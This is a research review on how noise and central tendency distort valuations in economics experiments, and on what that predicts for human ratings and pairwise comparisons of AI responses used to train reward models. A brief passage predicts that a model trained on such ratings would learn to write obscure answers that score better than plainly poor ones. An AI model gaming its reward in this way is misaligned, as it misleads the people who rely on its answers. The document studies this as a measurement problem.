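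Both statements can be true. If most of the careful participants value a mirror correctly and a minority err in the direction of the pattern, the median will be right but the average will be off. Careless answers could produce the same result, because random switching in a price list makes low values look too high and high values too low. The average alone therefore cannot show whether participants misjudged the mirrors or some answered carelessly.

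One of the critics adds on the blog Data Colada that the original paper does not explain exactly how complexity would lead to these valuations. The formal models in which valuations are pulled towards the centre offer an explanation, but Oprea's main comparison was not designed to distinguish between those models.

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of inference more generally, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. The experiments covered both caution about small gambles and the common ratio effect, in which people prefer a sure $3 to an 80% chance of $4 but prefer a 40% chance of $4 to a 50% chance of $3. The second pair is the first with each chance halved, so under expected utility theory the preference should not change.

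Some people mistake a riskless task for a gamble when it looks like one, so they treat the two alike. Bernheim and colleagues addressed this confusion by highlighting the absence of risk in some versions of the task and by separately analysing the decisions that people had understood. With either method, both patterns stayed strong in the gambles but shrank sharply in the riskless tasks. The researchers also argue that the remaining similarity did not show that people's choices about gambles were mistakes.

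These results concern choice patterns other than the fourfold pattern, so they do not directly refute Oprea's finding. But they make the 97% figure hard to take at face value, because confusion about the payment rule would have pushed it towards 100%. Bernheim and colleagues also found a problem with measuring noise by asking people how confident they are in a decision. People often reported low confidence because the gamble might turn out badly or because they liked both options about equally, even when they did not think they could have chosen better.

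Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that mirrors can produce the fourfold pattern but rejects Oprea's conclusion. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky based prospect theory on general principles of perception, such as the way people judge brightness and temperature by comparison with what they are used to. They warned that its departures from expected utility would lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". On this view, finding the same pattern without risk supports probability weighting, and complexity helps to explain the pattern but does not replace the theory that describes it.

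This disagreement is partly about words. Oprea uses "preference" only for a ranking that reflects what is good for the person, whereas economists commonly use it for whatever people's choices reveal, including their mistakes. Wakker also expects that, with the right incentives and clear instructions, researchers will be able to show the pattern in mirrors convincingly, although a first attempt by George Wu did not. For the critique of certainty equivalents, it matters whether people misjudge the value itself or distort it when they state a number. Harbaugh and colleagues' results favour distortion, since the pattern in prices disappeared when people chose directly. But Oprea mentions a follow-up experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly the same direct choices about mirrors as about lotteries, so removing the response scale may not remove everything the two have in common.

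### Noise without bias

O'Donoghue and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which applies to all comparisons between choices and valuations. When answers are noisy, the share of people who choose the safer option can differ from the share who give it the higher value, even if preferences are stable and neither method is biased.

Suppose a gamble is worth exactly $20 to someone. In each task, this person acts as if it were worth $20 plus a random error. The errors follow a normal distribution and average zero, but their standard deviation is $4 in direct choices and $2 in valuations. For a sure amount y, the two probabilities are

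P(chooses y) = Φ((y − 20) ÷ 4) and P(values the gamble below y) = Φ((y − 20) ÷ 2),

where Φ, as before, converts a normal score into a probability. This gives:

| Sure amount | Chooses the sure amount | Values the gamble below the sure amount |
|---|---|---|
| $18 | 31% | 16% |
| $20 | 50% | 50% |
| $22 | 69% | 84% |

Responses in the noisier task are always closer to an even split. With a sure amount of $18, the person looks more cautious when choosing, and with $22 they look more cautious when valuing, though their attitude to risk never changes. Under assumptions economists often make, O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that the shares match only if the sure amount equals the average value that people in the population place on the gamble. Experimenters rarely know that value in advance, so they should expect the shares to differ.

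This could explain why choices have often seemed more cautious than valuations. If choices are noisier and experimenters mostly offer sums below what people think the gambles are worth, their experiments will resemble the first row of the table. In the newer of the two datasets that O'Donoghue and colleagues analyse, the sum offered was below the average valuation in about 70% of observations.

A fairer test is whether the two shares are on the same side of one half. They must be if preferences are stable and symmetrically distributed, and if the noise is symmetric and unrelated to preferences. If we assume only that each person's noise is symmetric, the shares can differ by as much as 50 percentage points, because people with different tastes may also differ in how noisy their choices and valuations are.

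O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these tests to 323 earlier experiments, mostly on preference reversals, and to 424 comparisons from two recent studies by McGranaghan and colleagues, in which the same people made choices and gave valuations. Choices were more cautious than valuations in 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the recent comparisons. A conventional test for a difference in that direction was significant in 56% of each set. But only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the recent comparisons clearly failed the same-side test, so 80–90% were consistent with stable preferences. Under the weakest assumptions, 3% of the earlier experiments and none of the recent comparisons failed.

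Passing such a test is weak evidence that preferences are stable. The same-side rule allows half of the possible combinations of the two shares, and the earlier experiments averaged only about 100 participants. A stricter test uses each person's own answers. When someone values a gamble at $15 and most people value it at $25, random error has probably made the answer too low. If this person then chooses between the gamble and a sure $15, they should pick the gamble more than half the time. In the recent data, people in this position chose the safer option 55% of the time, which stable preferences with symmetric noise cannot easily explain.

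For the most demanding analysis, O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed that both preferences and noise follow normal distributions. They divided the recent data into 84 groupings, each with one valuation task and several related choices, and estimated the average preference separately from the choices and from the valuations. The two estimates differed significantly in 77% of the groupings by one statistical method and in 82% by another. Stability had easily passed the simple tests, but it failed in most groupings once the researchers used all the data.

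These differences had no overall direction. Choices were the more cautious in 54% of groupings by the first method and 48% by the second. The type of question mattered more:

| Options compared | Which answers tended to be more cautious |
|---|---|
| A sure amount and a lottery with two outcomes | Choices |
| A sure amount and a lottery with three outcomes | Valuations |
| Two lotteries with two outcomes each | Neither |

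Choices were also about twice as variable as valuations in this analysis. If preferences are stable, most of the extra variation must be noise, and valuations are the more precise measure. That counts against treating direct choices as the natural standard for judging valuations. But someone who always switched in the middle row of a price list, whatever they thought of the lottery, would give perfectly steady but uninformative valuations. A pull toward the middle reduces the spread of people's answers, so it could explain some of the steadiness that O'Donoghue and colleagues found.

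The argument by O'Donoghue and colleagues weakens one kind of evidence for the critique of certainty equivalents, but it does not test the critique's main claim. They assume that noise is symmetric and leaves the average answer correct, whereas Khaw and colleagues and Shubatt and Yang hold that noise makes valuations systematically too high or too low. O'Donoghue and colleagues call this the fundamental difference between the two approaches. When their tests reject stability, the cause could be unstable preferences, a biased method or a wrong assumption about the noise. They also report a sign that symmetry fails in the recent data, where the median valuation was $2.77 above the average.

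Some of the earlier results are hard to explain by symmetric noise. In Harbaugh and colleagues' experiment, 69% of students chose to face a 10% chance of losing $20 instead of paying $2, but only 20% gave prices that favoured that choice. These shares are clearly on opposite sides of one half, although the gap is just small enough to pass the most lenient test. Symmetric noise is even less able to explain the experiments that changed the spacing of a price list, because they compared valuations with other valuations, and errors that average zero cannot change the average valuation, however large they are.

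## What the models predict for ratings and comparisons of AI responses

Economists built the models of noisy valuation to explain how people price gambles. The models can also be applied to people who judge AI responses, but the results are predictions rather than findings, and the reliability of each prediction depends on how closely judging responses resembles pricing gambles.

A rating is most like a valuation on a bounded scale, and a comparison is a direct choice. A graded comparison is a valuation of a difference, because the annotator judges how far apart two responses are and then places that distance on a scale.

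None of these tasks contains a lottery. No annotator states what chance of a perfect answer would be as good as the answer on the screen, so the contrast between certainty equivalents and probability equivalents does not apply literally. The more general idea that an unsure person's answer depends on the response scale may still apply. This idea doesn't depend on risk if Oprea is right that people misprice riskless payments in the same way as lotteries, but critics dispute how well the participants understood the task.

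The analogy is weakest for true value, because a rating does not equate the response with anything else. An annotator who gives every decent response a 3 is following a habit, not making a mistake. The models can therefore be tested on how ratings relate to one another, such as which of two responses gets the higher rating, but not on whether a 4 should have been a 5.

### When every rating shrinks by the same proportion

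Put quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that ratings follow the same kind of rule as the prices in the earlier illustration:

rating = w × true value + (1 − w) × 0.5.

If w is 0.5 for every response, responses worth 0.8 and 0.6 get ratings of 0.65 and 0.55. The gap is halved, but the better response still gets the higher rating, as it would for any w above zero. A developer who generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one would still keep the same one.

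Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gap, because developers combine the reward with a penalty for moving the language model away from its starting point. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the best trade-off between the two. If the model initially gives response y to prompt x with probability π₀(y | x), the optimum is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) ÷ β),

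where β is the strength of the penalty. Only the ratio of reward to β matters. Suppose the two responses start out equally likely and β is 0.1. The true values make the better response e², or 7.4, times as likely as the other, while the shrunken ratings make it only 2.7 times as likely. Halving β to 0.05 restores the 7.4. Developers have to find a good β by experiment anyway, so they may correct for uniform shrinkage without knowing that it exists.

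A midpoint that differs between prompts is harmless at this stage too, because it adds the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt, and that amount cancels when the probabilities are normalized to sum to one.

Uniform shrinkage makes differences between responses harder to detect. On a five-point scale, a w of 0.5 compresses true values of 1 to 5 into the range from 2 to 4, so annotators who have to answer in whole points will give more ties. If the random error in their ratings stays the same while the gaps halve, a developer can still detect a gap equally well, but needs four times as many ratings.

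No single value of β can correct the penalty when w differs between prompts. Suppose w is 0.9 for easy prompts and 0.5 for hard ones. The penalty is then effectively 1.1 times as strong as intended on the easy prompts and twice as strong on the hard ones. The language model would still learn the right order of responses to each prompt, but it would change its behaviour less on the hard prompts than the annotators' real preferences warrant.

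### When some responses are harder to judge

The order itself can change when w differs between responses to the same prompt. Take a response worth 0.8 that is hard to judge, perhaps because it rests on an unfamiliar argument, and give it a w of 0.5. A plainer response is worth 0.7 and has a w of 0.9. Their ratings are

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 and 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68.

The worse response gets the higher average rating whenever the hard response's w falls below 0.6. Because the error is in the average, collecting ratings from a thousand annotators with the same difficulty would not correct it.

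Below the midpoint, hard-to-judge responses have the advantage instead. A hard-to-judge response worth 0.2 gets a rating of 0.35, while an easy-to-judge one worth 0.3 gets 0.32. A language model trained on such ratings would learn to write good answers that are easy to recognise as good, which may not be a problem. It would also learn to write obscure answers when it cannot write good ones, because they score better than plainly poor ones.

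Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, show that reversals of this kind occur with lotteries. They asked 252 people to value pairs of lotteries with equal expected values. In one pair, the risky lottery was a 2% chance of $30 and the safe one a 20% chance of $3. In another, the risky lottery was an 18% chance of $30 and the safe one a 20% chance of $27. Each person valued the lotteries in four different units, and the majority's ranking depended on the units:

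| Units of the valuation | Higher value when the risky lottery was a 2% or 4% chance of $30 | Higher value when it was a 16% or 18% chance of $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount to be won with a 20% chance | Risky | Safe |
| Amount to be won with a 50% chance | Risky | Risky |
| Chance of winning $30 | Safe | Risky |
| Chance of winning $40 | Safe | Safe |

They give the same explanation as the worked example, that w is highest for the lottery that most resembles the units of the answer. A scale from 1 to 5 does not resemble one response more than another, so any difference in w would have to come from the responses themselves.

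Shubatt and Yang also prove that the difference between two valuations can be informative even when the valuations themselves are wrong, provided that the two options are equally hard to value. The gap between the ratings of two short factual answers should therefore be more reliable than the gap between the ratings of a short answer and a long proof. Two responses to the same prompt are often similarly hard to value, so reversals should be less common than the example might suggest.

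The example also assumes that every rating moves towards the same midpoint. In the 2026 model, a valuation moves towards the centre of the range that the person cannot rule out. An annotator who can tell only that a response deserves at least a 3 would rate it about 4. If the hard response in the example moved towards 0.75 instead of 0.5, its rating would be about 0.78, still higher than the other response's. The reversal therefore happens only if the annotator cannot tell that the better response is good.

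Suppose the same response contains one claim that the annotator cannot check, and the whole answer is worthless if that claim is false. Scores of 1 and 2 are now possible, so the centre of the range drops from 4 to 3. This version of the model therefore predicts that the rating will fall by much more than a small chance of error justifies. Shubatt and Yang use the same mechanism to explain why people price a lottery much lower once it has even a slight chance of paying the lowest prize.

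### What Bradley–Terry makes of hard comparisons

Comparisons avoid the rating scale, but noise affects them too. Shubatt and Yang's model of direct choice covers options with several qualities as well as lotteries. If U is the total value of an option, and β_k times x_k is the value that it gets from quality k, the ease of comparing x and y depends on

|U(x) − U(y)| ÷ Σ |β_k(x_k − y_k)|.

The denominator adds the sizes of all the advantages and disadvantages, so they don't cancel. The ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good in every respect, and close to 0 when large advantages and large disadvantages nearly balance.

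Suppose annotators have the same tastes and care only about accuracy and brevity, measured in points of value. In a pair of similar responses, the better one is 8 points ahead on accuracy and 2 behind on brevity, so it is worth 6 points more and the ratio is 6 ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.6. In a pair of dissimilar responses, the better one is 33 points ahead on accuracy and 27 behind on brevity. It is also worth 6 points more, but the ratio is only 6 ÷ (33 + 27) = 0.1. In the simplest version of Shubatt and Yang's formula for choice probabilities, the share of annotators who pick the better response is 0.5 + 0.5 × ratio. That share would be 80% for the similar pair and 55% for the dissimilar one.

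The Bradley–Terry model turns these shares into reward gaps by taking log-odds. The gap is log(80 ÷ 20) = 1.39 for the similar pair and log(55 ÷ 45) = 0.20 for the dissimilar pair. The first gap is about seven times the second, even though both pairs have the same difference in value and the majority chose the better response in each.

Wrong gaps can also produce a wrong order. Let response A be the best of three. Response B resembles it but is 8 points less accurate and 2 points better on brevity. Response C is 36 points less accurate than A and 24 points better on brevity. The same formula gives:

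| Pair | True gap in value | Share who pick the better response | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 80% | 1.39 |
| A and C | 12 | 60% | 0.41 |
| B and C | 6 | 56% | 0.24 |

No set of rewards can match all three rows, because the gap between A and C would have to equal the sum of the other two gaps. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit puts B 0.90 below A and C 0.79 below A. C then ranks above B, although B is worth 6 points more and most annotators prefer it. With equal numbers of comparisons, the model ranks responses by their total share of wins. C wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 44% of those with B, while B wins 56% of its comparisons with C but only 20% of those with A. B ranks below C because it resembles A, a better response, and the resemblance makes B's faults easy to see.

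*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the probability that one response beats another, without assuming that each response has a hidden score. If some set of scores reproduces all of those probabilities, Bradley–Terry training recovers the probabilities, given enough data and a flexible enough reward model. If no set of scores does, training finds the scores whose predictions come closest on average, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

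The choice of pairs therefore affects the rewards, even if the responses and the annotators' tastes stay the same. If annotators in the example never compared B with C, the model would fit the remaining data perfectly and put C ahead of B by 0.98. If they compared B with C far more often than the other pairs, the order would be correct.

More data does not reduce this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on two sets of simulated comparisons, one that fitted the Bradley–Terry model and one that did not, built so that both had the same best-fitting scores. After 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted preference probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second. The learned scores were about equally close to the best-fitting scores in both cases, so most of the extra error came from the form of the model.

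They also give a sufficient condition for the model to fit, which is that the winning and losing responses to any given prompt arise independently. A strong violation, such as a dataset in which someone produced each winner by editing the loser, suggests that the model may be wrong for the data. Edited pairs are also very similar, so Shubatt and Yang's model predicts unusually high agreement and therefore inflated reward gaps.

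Some inconsistent judgements do more harm than others. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), a study of AI models used as judges, shows that reversing a verdict changes the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood by exactly the size of the true gap. Reversals between nearly equal responses have little effect and average out, while those between responses that are far apart compress the recovered scale and worsen the ranking. A and C are the more harmful kind of pair, because they have the largest true gap in the example but only 60% agreement.

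Zhao's warning that labels become noisy when two responses are too much alike is compatible with Shubatt and Yang's prediction, though the two seem opposed. Similar responses usually differ little in value, and a small difference in value makes any choice noisy. Shubatt and Yang's prediction holds the value difference fixed, and a test that let it vary could not isolate the effect of similarity.

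In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) treat agreement and response time as noisy signals of preference strength that are comparable only within a group, such as one annotator's judgments. In simulations with response times, their method matched Bradley–Terry's performance with 61–83% of the data. Grouping by annotator would not remove the problem described here, since the same annotator may judge both pairs of similar responses and pairs of dissimilar ones, but grouping pairs by how similar their responses are might.

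### Graded comparisons and rankings

The middle of a graded scale means no difference, so a pull to the centre should make a preference look weaker without reversing it. Graded comparisons should therefore preserve order better than ratings do, but the sizes of the grades would still be misleading. Suppose that, on a scale from −3 to 3, a pair that is hard to compare has a true difference of 2 and a w of 0.4, while an easy pair has a true difference of 1 and a w of 0.9. Their average grades would be 0.8 and 0.9. A margin like the one Meta used for Llama 2 would then require a wider reward gap for the pair with the smaller true difference. If grades are distorted in this way, the many developers who discard them lose less information than they appear to.

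This prediction and the claim that plain comparisons are unbiased both fail if annotators start out expecting one response to be better, as Khaw and colleagues' model allows. For example, annotators who have learned that the longer response usually wins should lean towards it whenever they are unsure, as much in a simple choice as on a graded scale.

Ranking several responses introduces another problem, because a third response can bias the comparison of two others. In Shubatt and Yang's model, people who cannot compare two options directly draw on easier comparisons with a third. Suppose an annotator has almost no idea whether X or Y is better, and a third response, Z, is worse than both but much easier to compare with Y. The annotator learns that Y beats Z but learns little about X, which could be the worst of the three. The annotator will therefore rank Y above X more than half the time,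 even if X is better. Marketing researchers call this the decoy effect. Ranking nine responses from the same few AI models creates many opportunities for it.

To test any of these predictions, researchers need to know the quality of the responses in advance. For instance, they could plant a known number of errors in good answers and vary how hard the errors are to spot.

| Format | Predicted distortion | Observation that would refute it |
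|---|---|---|
| Rating | Ratings of hard-to-judge responses lie closer to the middle, so good ones score too low and poor ones too high | At equal quality, hard and easy responses get the same average rating at both ends of the scale |
| Comparison | Agreement is lower for dissimilar responses than for similar ones with the same gap in value | At equal gaps, agreement does not depend on similarity |
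| Graded comparison | Annotators understate the difference between responses that are hard to compare | At equal gaps, average grades do not depend on how hard the comparison is |
| Ranking | Adding a slightly worse version of one response raises that response above a dissimilar rival | The added response does not affect how annotators order the other two |

### The case against transfer

Khaw and colleagues assume that people want to answer as accurately as they can because accuracy pays best. A sceptic could object that annotators aren't paid for the accuracy of each rating, so they have less reason to adjust a vague impression in light of experience, and that their errors may just be carelessness that a bonus would fix.

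Payment seems to matter less than that. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, raised the stakes a hundredfold, to more than a month's income. People took 40% longer to answer, but their performance improved slightly or not at all. In the published version, the participants were 1,236 college students in Nairobi who faced no incentive, ordinary payments or very high ones. None of the four biases studied is a pull to the centre, although anchoring is close to it. Carelessness would also shrink ratings by itself. If annotators click at random on a fifth of all responses, every average rating moves a fifth of the way to the middle, which is the nearly harmless kind of shrinkage. Random clicking does serious harm only if it is more common for some responses than for others, as it would be if annotators did not read the long ones.

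Developers can also standardise each annotator's ratings by subtracting that person's average and dividing by the spread of their scores. This removes the effect of harsh marking and any shrinkage that affects all of a person's ratings equally. It also helps when one annotator gets mostly hard prompts and another mostly easy ones, because it spreads out the first annotator's ratings, which are bunched together. It doesn't correct the order of the two responses in the worked example. If the same person rated them 0.65 and 0.68, subtracting the same average and dividing by the same spread leaves them in the wrong order.

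Averaging over many annotators works if their errors are symmetric. O'Donoghue and colleagues assume this, and most of the experiments they examined were consistent with it, but Shubatt and Yang's experiment is hard to reconcile with it. Two independent answers that are each more likely to be right than wrong cannot contradict each other more than half the time. Yet in all twelve cases where a change of units reversed the majority's ranking, more than half of the participants contradicted themselves (up to 73%), and the excess was statistically significant in six. Averaging such answers gives whichever ranking the units favour. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, likewise report that average decisions move towards an intermediate option when people are unsure of the best choice, or when the experimenter makes the problem complex.

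A better argument from averaging is that the reward model pools information from many thousands of responses. If the responses that are hard to judge have nothing else in common, their distortions act as random noise and largely cancel. The distortion survives training only if difficulty correlates with something the reward model can detect in the text, such as length or technical vocabulary. It probably does, but this is a guess about the data, and the models of valuation don't predict it.

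The remaining objection is that a written answer is very different from a lottery, because people judge text every day and a paragraph gives them many more clues to its quality than two numbers give to the value of a gamble. *Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether the effect is limited to gambles. It reports 30 experiments on economic decisions, including forming beliefs and playing strategic games as well as choosing and valuing. In 93% of them, people who were less sure of their best decision responded less to the facts that should have determined it. Where a problem had a correct answer, responses always varied less with those facts than they should have. None of the experiments involved judging prose, but the effect followed people's uncertainty across very different tasks.

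Enke, Graeber and colleagues add in the 2026 version of their paper that the flattening is weak or absent when a problem is easy. The models therefore predict almost no distortion when the extra clues in rich material make quality obvious, as when one response answers the question and the other ignores it. They predict more distortion than in any two-outcome gamble when the clues conflict, or when an annotator has five minutes to check a proof that would take an hour.

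## Experiments that compare rating with comparing

If people compare two things by silently scoring each one, an experimenter could collect their scores instead of asking for comparisons. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this idea in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, with seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 100 workers to rate or compare the same items. Raters gave a number for each item, such as the share of a box that a circle filled. The other workers saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger value.

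The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons. A worker who put one circle at 40% and the next at 30% counted as having picked the first, and a tie counted as half an error. Five tasks had right answers. Product taglines and image search results had none, so "error" there means how often workers disagreed with one another. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) published revised figures in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*:

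| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when rating | Median time comparing | Median time rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
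| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors in every task except the taglines. But only the gaps for circles and piano notes are large, and with about 50 workers per format, the others could be due to chance. The 2014 table showed a far bigger advantage for comparing in the city distances task, where ratings had an error rate of 46%. The times are hard to interpret because workers who saw the items in pairs may have given only half as many answers. If so, comparing was faster per item but not per answer.

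### Do people score first and then compare?

Shah and colleagues concluded that people do not compare items by first scoring each one. Someone who sees two circles side by side can tell which is bigger without knowing the area of either. If people compared circles by estimating both areas, converting the raters' written estimates into comparisons should have given an error rate of about 6%, but it gave 17%. Harsh or generous marking cannot explain the difference, because both estimates in each pair came from the same worker.

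Another explanation is that people do form an impression of each item but lose accuracy when they turn it into a number, as in Khaw and colleagues' model of bidding. Rounding would also add error, since a worker who answers in steps of 10% will often give two circles the same number. Under any of these explanations, a rating contains some error that a direct comparison avoids.

The error rates do not show whether ratings are biased as well as noisy. A uniform pull towards the middle of the scale would not change the order of the ratings, so the converted comparisons would be just as accurate. Detecting such a pull would require checking whether workers overestimated small circles and underestimated large ones. Shah and colleagues measured only the noise, but they put their data online, so others could check. They also kept the scale for each task fixed, and some tasks, such as estimating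 distances, have no natural midpoint.

Their mathematical analysis assumes that the errors in ratings average zero. With n ratings spread evenly over d items, the average squared error per item is then

dσ² ÷ n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the error in a single rating. The error from comparisons depends on d and n in the same way, apart from a constant, so the better format depends on how noisy each one is and not on how much data there is. Shah and colleagues therefore advise testing both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing. But a bias of size b in the ratings would add b² to their error, whatever the value of n.

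The researchers also combined the answers of five workers at a time in three of the tasks, and comparisons gave the better order in all three. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats were about equally noisy, ratings were slightly better at recovering the sizes of the differences. The combined ratings of city distances are hard to reconcile with the revised table. Their rank correlation with the true distances was 0.085, which means that only about 54% of pairs were in the right order, yet the table implies that single raters got 80% right. The combined result fits the original error rate of 46% much better than the revised one.

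For lotteries, O'Donoghue and colleagues found that choices were noisier than valuations, the opposite of what happened with circles. One possible reason is that two circles differ only in size, while a lottery and a sum of money differ in several ways and are hard to compare. Two AI responses usually differ in several ways too, so the advantage that comparing had with circles may not carry over to them.

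### Ratings and comparisons of the same AI responses

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early language model. Thirteen Mechanical Turk workers rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared them in pairs, with "equal" as an option. Four people judged each item, and the main analysis pooled three of the four answers.

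The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs. In 45.0% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and in only 14.2% did they produce opposite winners. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time. The 40.6% figure has led to claims that most feedback would change if developers asked for it differently, but it counts a tie in one format and a winner in the other as a disagreement.

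Bansal and colleagues also measured how often people agree when they use the same format. They compared a fourth annotator's verdict on each pair with the majority verdict of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time. Changing the format therefore caused about as much disagreement as changing the annotator. These numbers may still understate the effect of format, because the comparison between formats pooled three people on each side, which should have removed some of the noise.

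More recent work confirms that people often disagree within a single format, and that many of these disagreements involve ties. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports, and two experts picked the same report 71.4% of the time. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of the disagreements between two annotators, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. In Bansal and colleagues' study, 76% of the mismatches between the two formats were also between a tie and a winner.

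Ratings produced more ties than comparisons did, 40.8% against 30.9%. A tendency to choose scores near the middle of the scale would have this effect, but so would any scale of seven whole numbers. About 80% of the ratings were above 4, and people often gave a perfect 7, so the ratings did not cluster around the middle. Without an independent measure of quality, nobody can tell whether those scores were too high, too low or about right.

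Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings from 1 to 7 with both responses in view. When they converted these to comparisons and checked them against the ratings of single responses, 58% of the results differed, almost the same share as before. Both sets of ratings used the same scale, so the disagreement must have come from noise or from seeing the two responses together, not from the units of the answer.

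The researchers suspect that people look for different things in the two formats. In one example, annotators comparing two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while raters who saw the dense response alone marked it down for not following the instructions. This would be a real format bias, similar to Lichtenstein and Slovic's idea that prices draw attention to payoffs, but the evidence for it is a handful of annotators' explanations. The researchers also found that the two formats disagreed mostly about responses of similar quality, which noise would explain equally well.

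The format people used to judge responses also affected how useful the training appeared. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using labels from the AI model GPT-3.5, and had each pick the best of 64 responses to 553 new prompts. People then judged these picks against responses from a stronger model. When people compared the responses directly, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained model's picks 39.2%, while unselected responses won 33.9%. When people rated the responses instead, the gains over unselected responses were nearly equal, at 4.3 and 5.0 percentage points. Ratings might favour a model trained on ratings, or they might be too noisy to show the difference. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points.

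### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment, in which the same people used both formats to judge 150 Chinese paintings instead of AI responses. Five experts in each of three types of painting rated every work from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, then compared paintings of the same type, with ties allowed. The researchers ranked the paintings separately for each expert and measured how well the experts' rankings matched, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

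Each expert gave a painting one rating per quality but compared it about 24 times, and the extra judgements alone would make the rankings from comparisons steadier. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements. Experts can share a bias, so greater agreement does not prove that comparisons are less biased. The closest the study came to checking accuracy was to test both methods against rough tiers of quality that the experts had settled in discussion. Comparisons put three paintings from different tiers in the right order 92% of the time, and ratings did so 86% of the time.

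Zhao and colleagues kept the ratings because comparisons alone cannot show how good a painting is in absolute terms. They used the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on to fix points on the scale, and used the comparisons to determine the order. This works only if the agreed ratings are accurate, and a bias that affected all the experts equally would carry over into the final scores.

Research on other material has found similar results. Zhao and colleagues cite Song and colleagues (2025), who found that people judging machine translations agreed more when they saw two translations side by side than when they marked the errors in each one separately. Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*, review similar evidence for sound recordings. They note a common explanation, that people rate each item relative to the ones they have already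 rated rather than against a fixed standard. Ratings would then depend on the order of the items, which would add noise if the order were random and bias if it were fixed.

A preference can also appear in a choice but not in separate judgements. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants gave similar ratings to a human's and an AI model's comments on ableist sentences. When asked which annotator they preferred overall, 43.9% picked the AI and 23.4% the human. But the question had changed along with the format. The researchers suspect that the overall choice reflected the AI's style and structure, which judgements about single sentences would not capture.

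Comparisons can also be more biased than scores, at least when AI models do the judging. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), researchers asked AI judges to assess only how well responses followed instructions, then added distracting features to the responses, such as an assertive or long-winded style. These features flipped about 35% of the judges' comparisons but only 9% of their scores. When two responses were equally good, the judges often picked the more assertive or wordier one rather than calling a tie. Because the researchers controlled the quality of the responses, they could separate bias from noise, which none of the studies of human annotators fully managed. People may not be misled to the same extent.

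The best data for answering such questions about people may already exist. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 ratings and comparisons of AI responses, with 25 annotators for each item. Averaging over that many annotators would remove much of the noise and show whether the two formats still rank the same responses differently. They used the data mainly to study how well AI judges and reward models match human opinion.

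### Repeating a graded comparison

Annotators disagree partly because their tastes differ and partly because each person is inconsistent. To measure the inconsistency separately, researchers have to ask the same person twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like AI responses that draw on stored facts about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs of responses again without seeing their earlier answers. They used a five-step scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

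| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Ignoring ties, we would expect 68% agreement if each answer matched the person's settled preference 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The 32% of answers that changed include smaller shifts, such as from "slightly better" to "about the same", as well as reversals.

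With 75 repeats, the 95% confidence interval for the overall figure runs from about 57% to 77%. The sample is large enough to show that people often fail to repeat a preference, but too small to estimate precisely how often. It is also too small to establish that strong preferences are more stable than weak ones. If they were equally stable, a gap of at least 15 points would still appear by chance about one time in six. The true uncertainty is greater because the answers came from only ten people. A reliable test would need roughly 150 repeats for each kind of preference.

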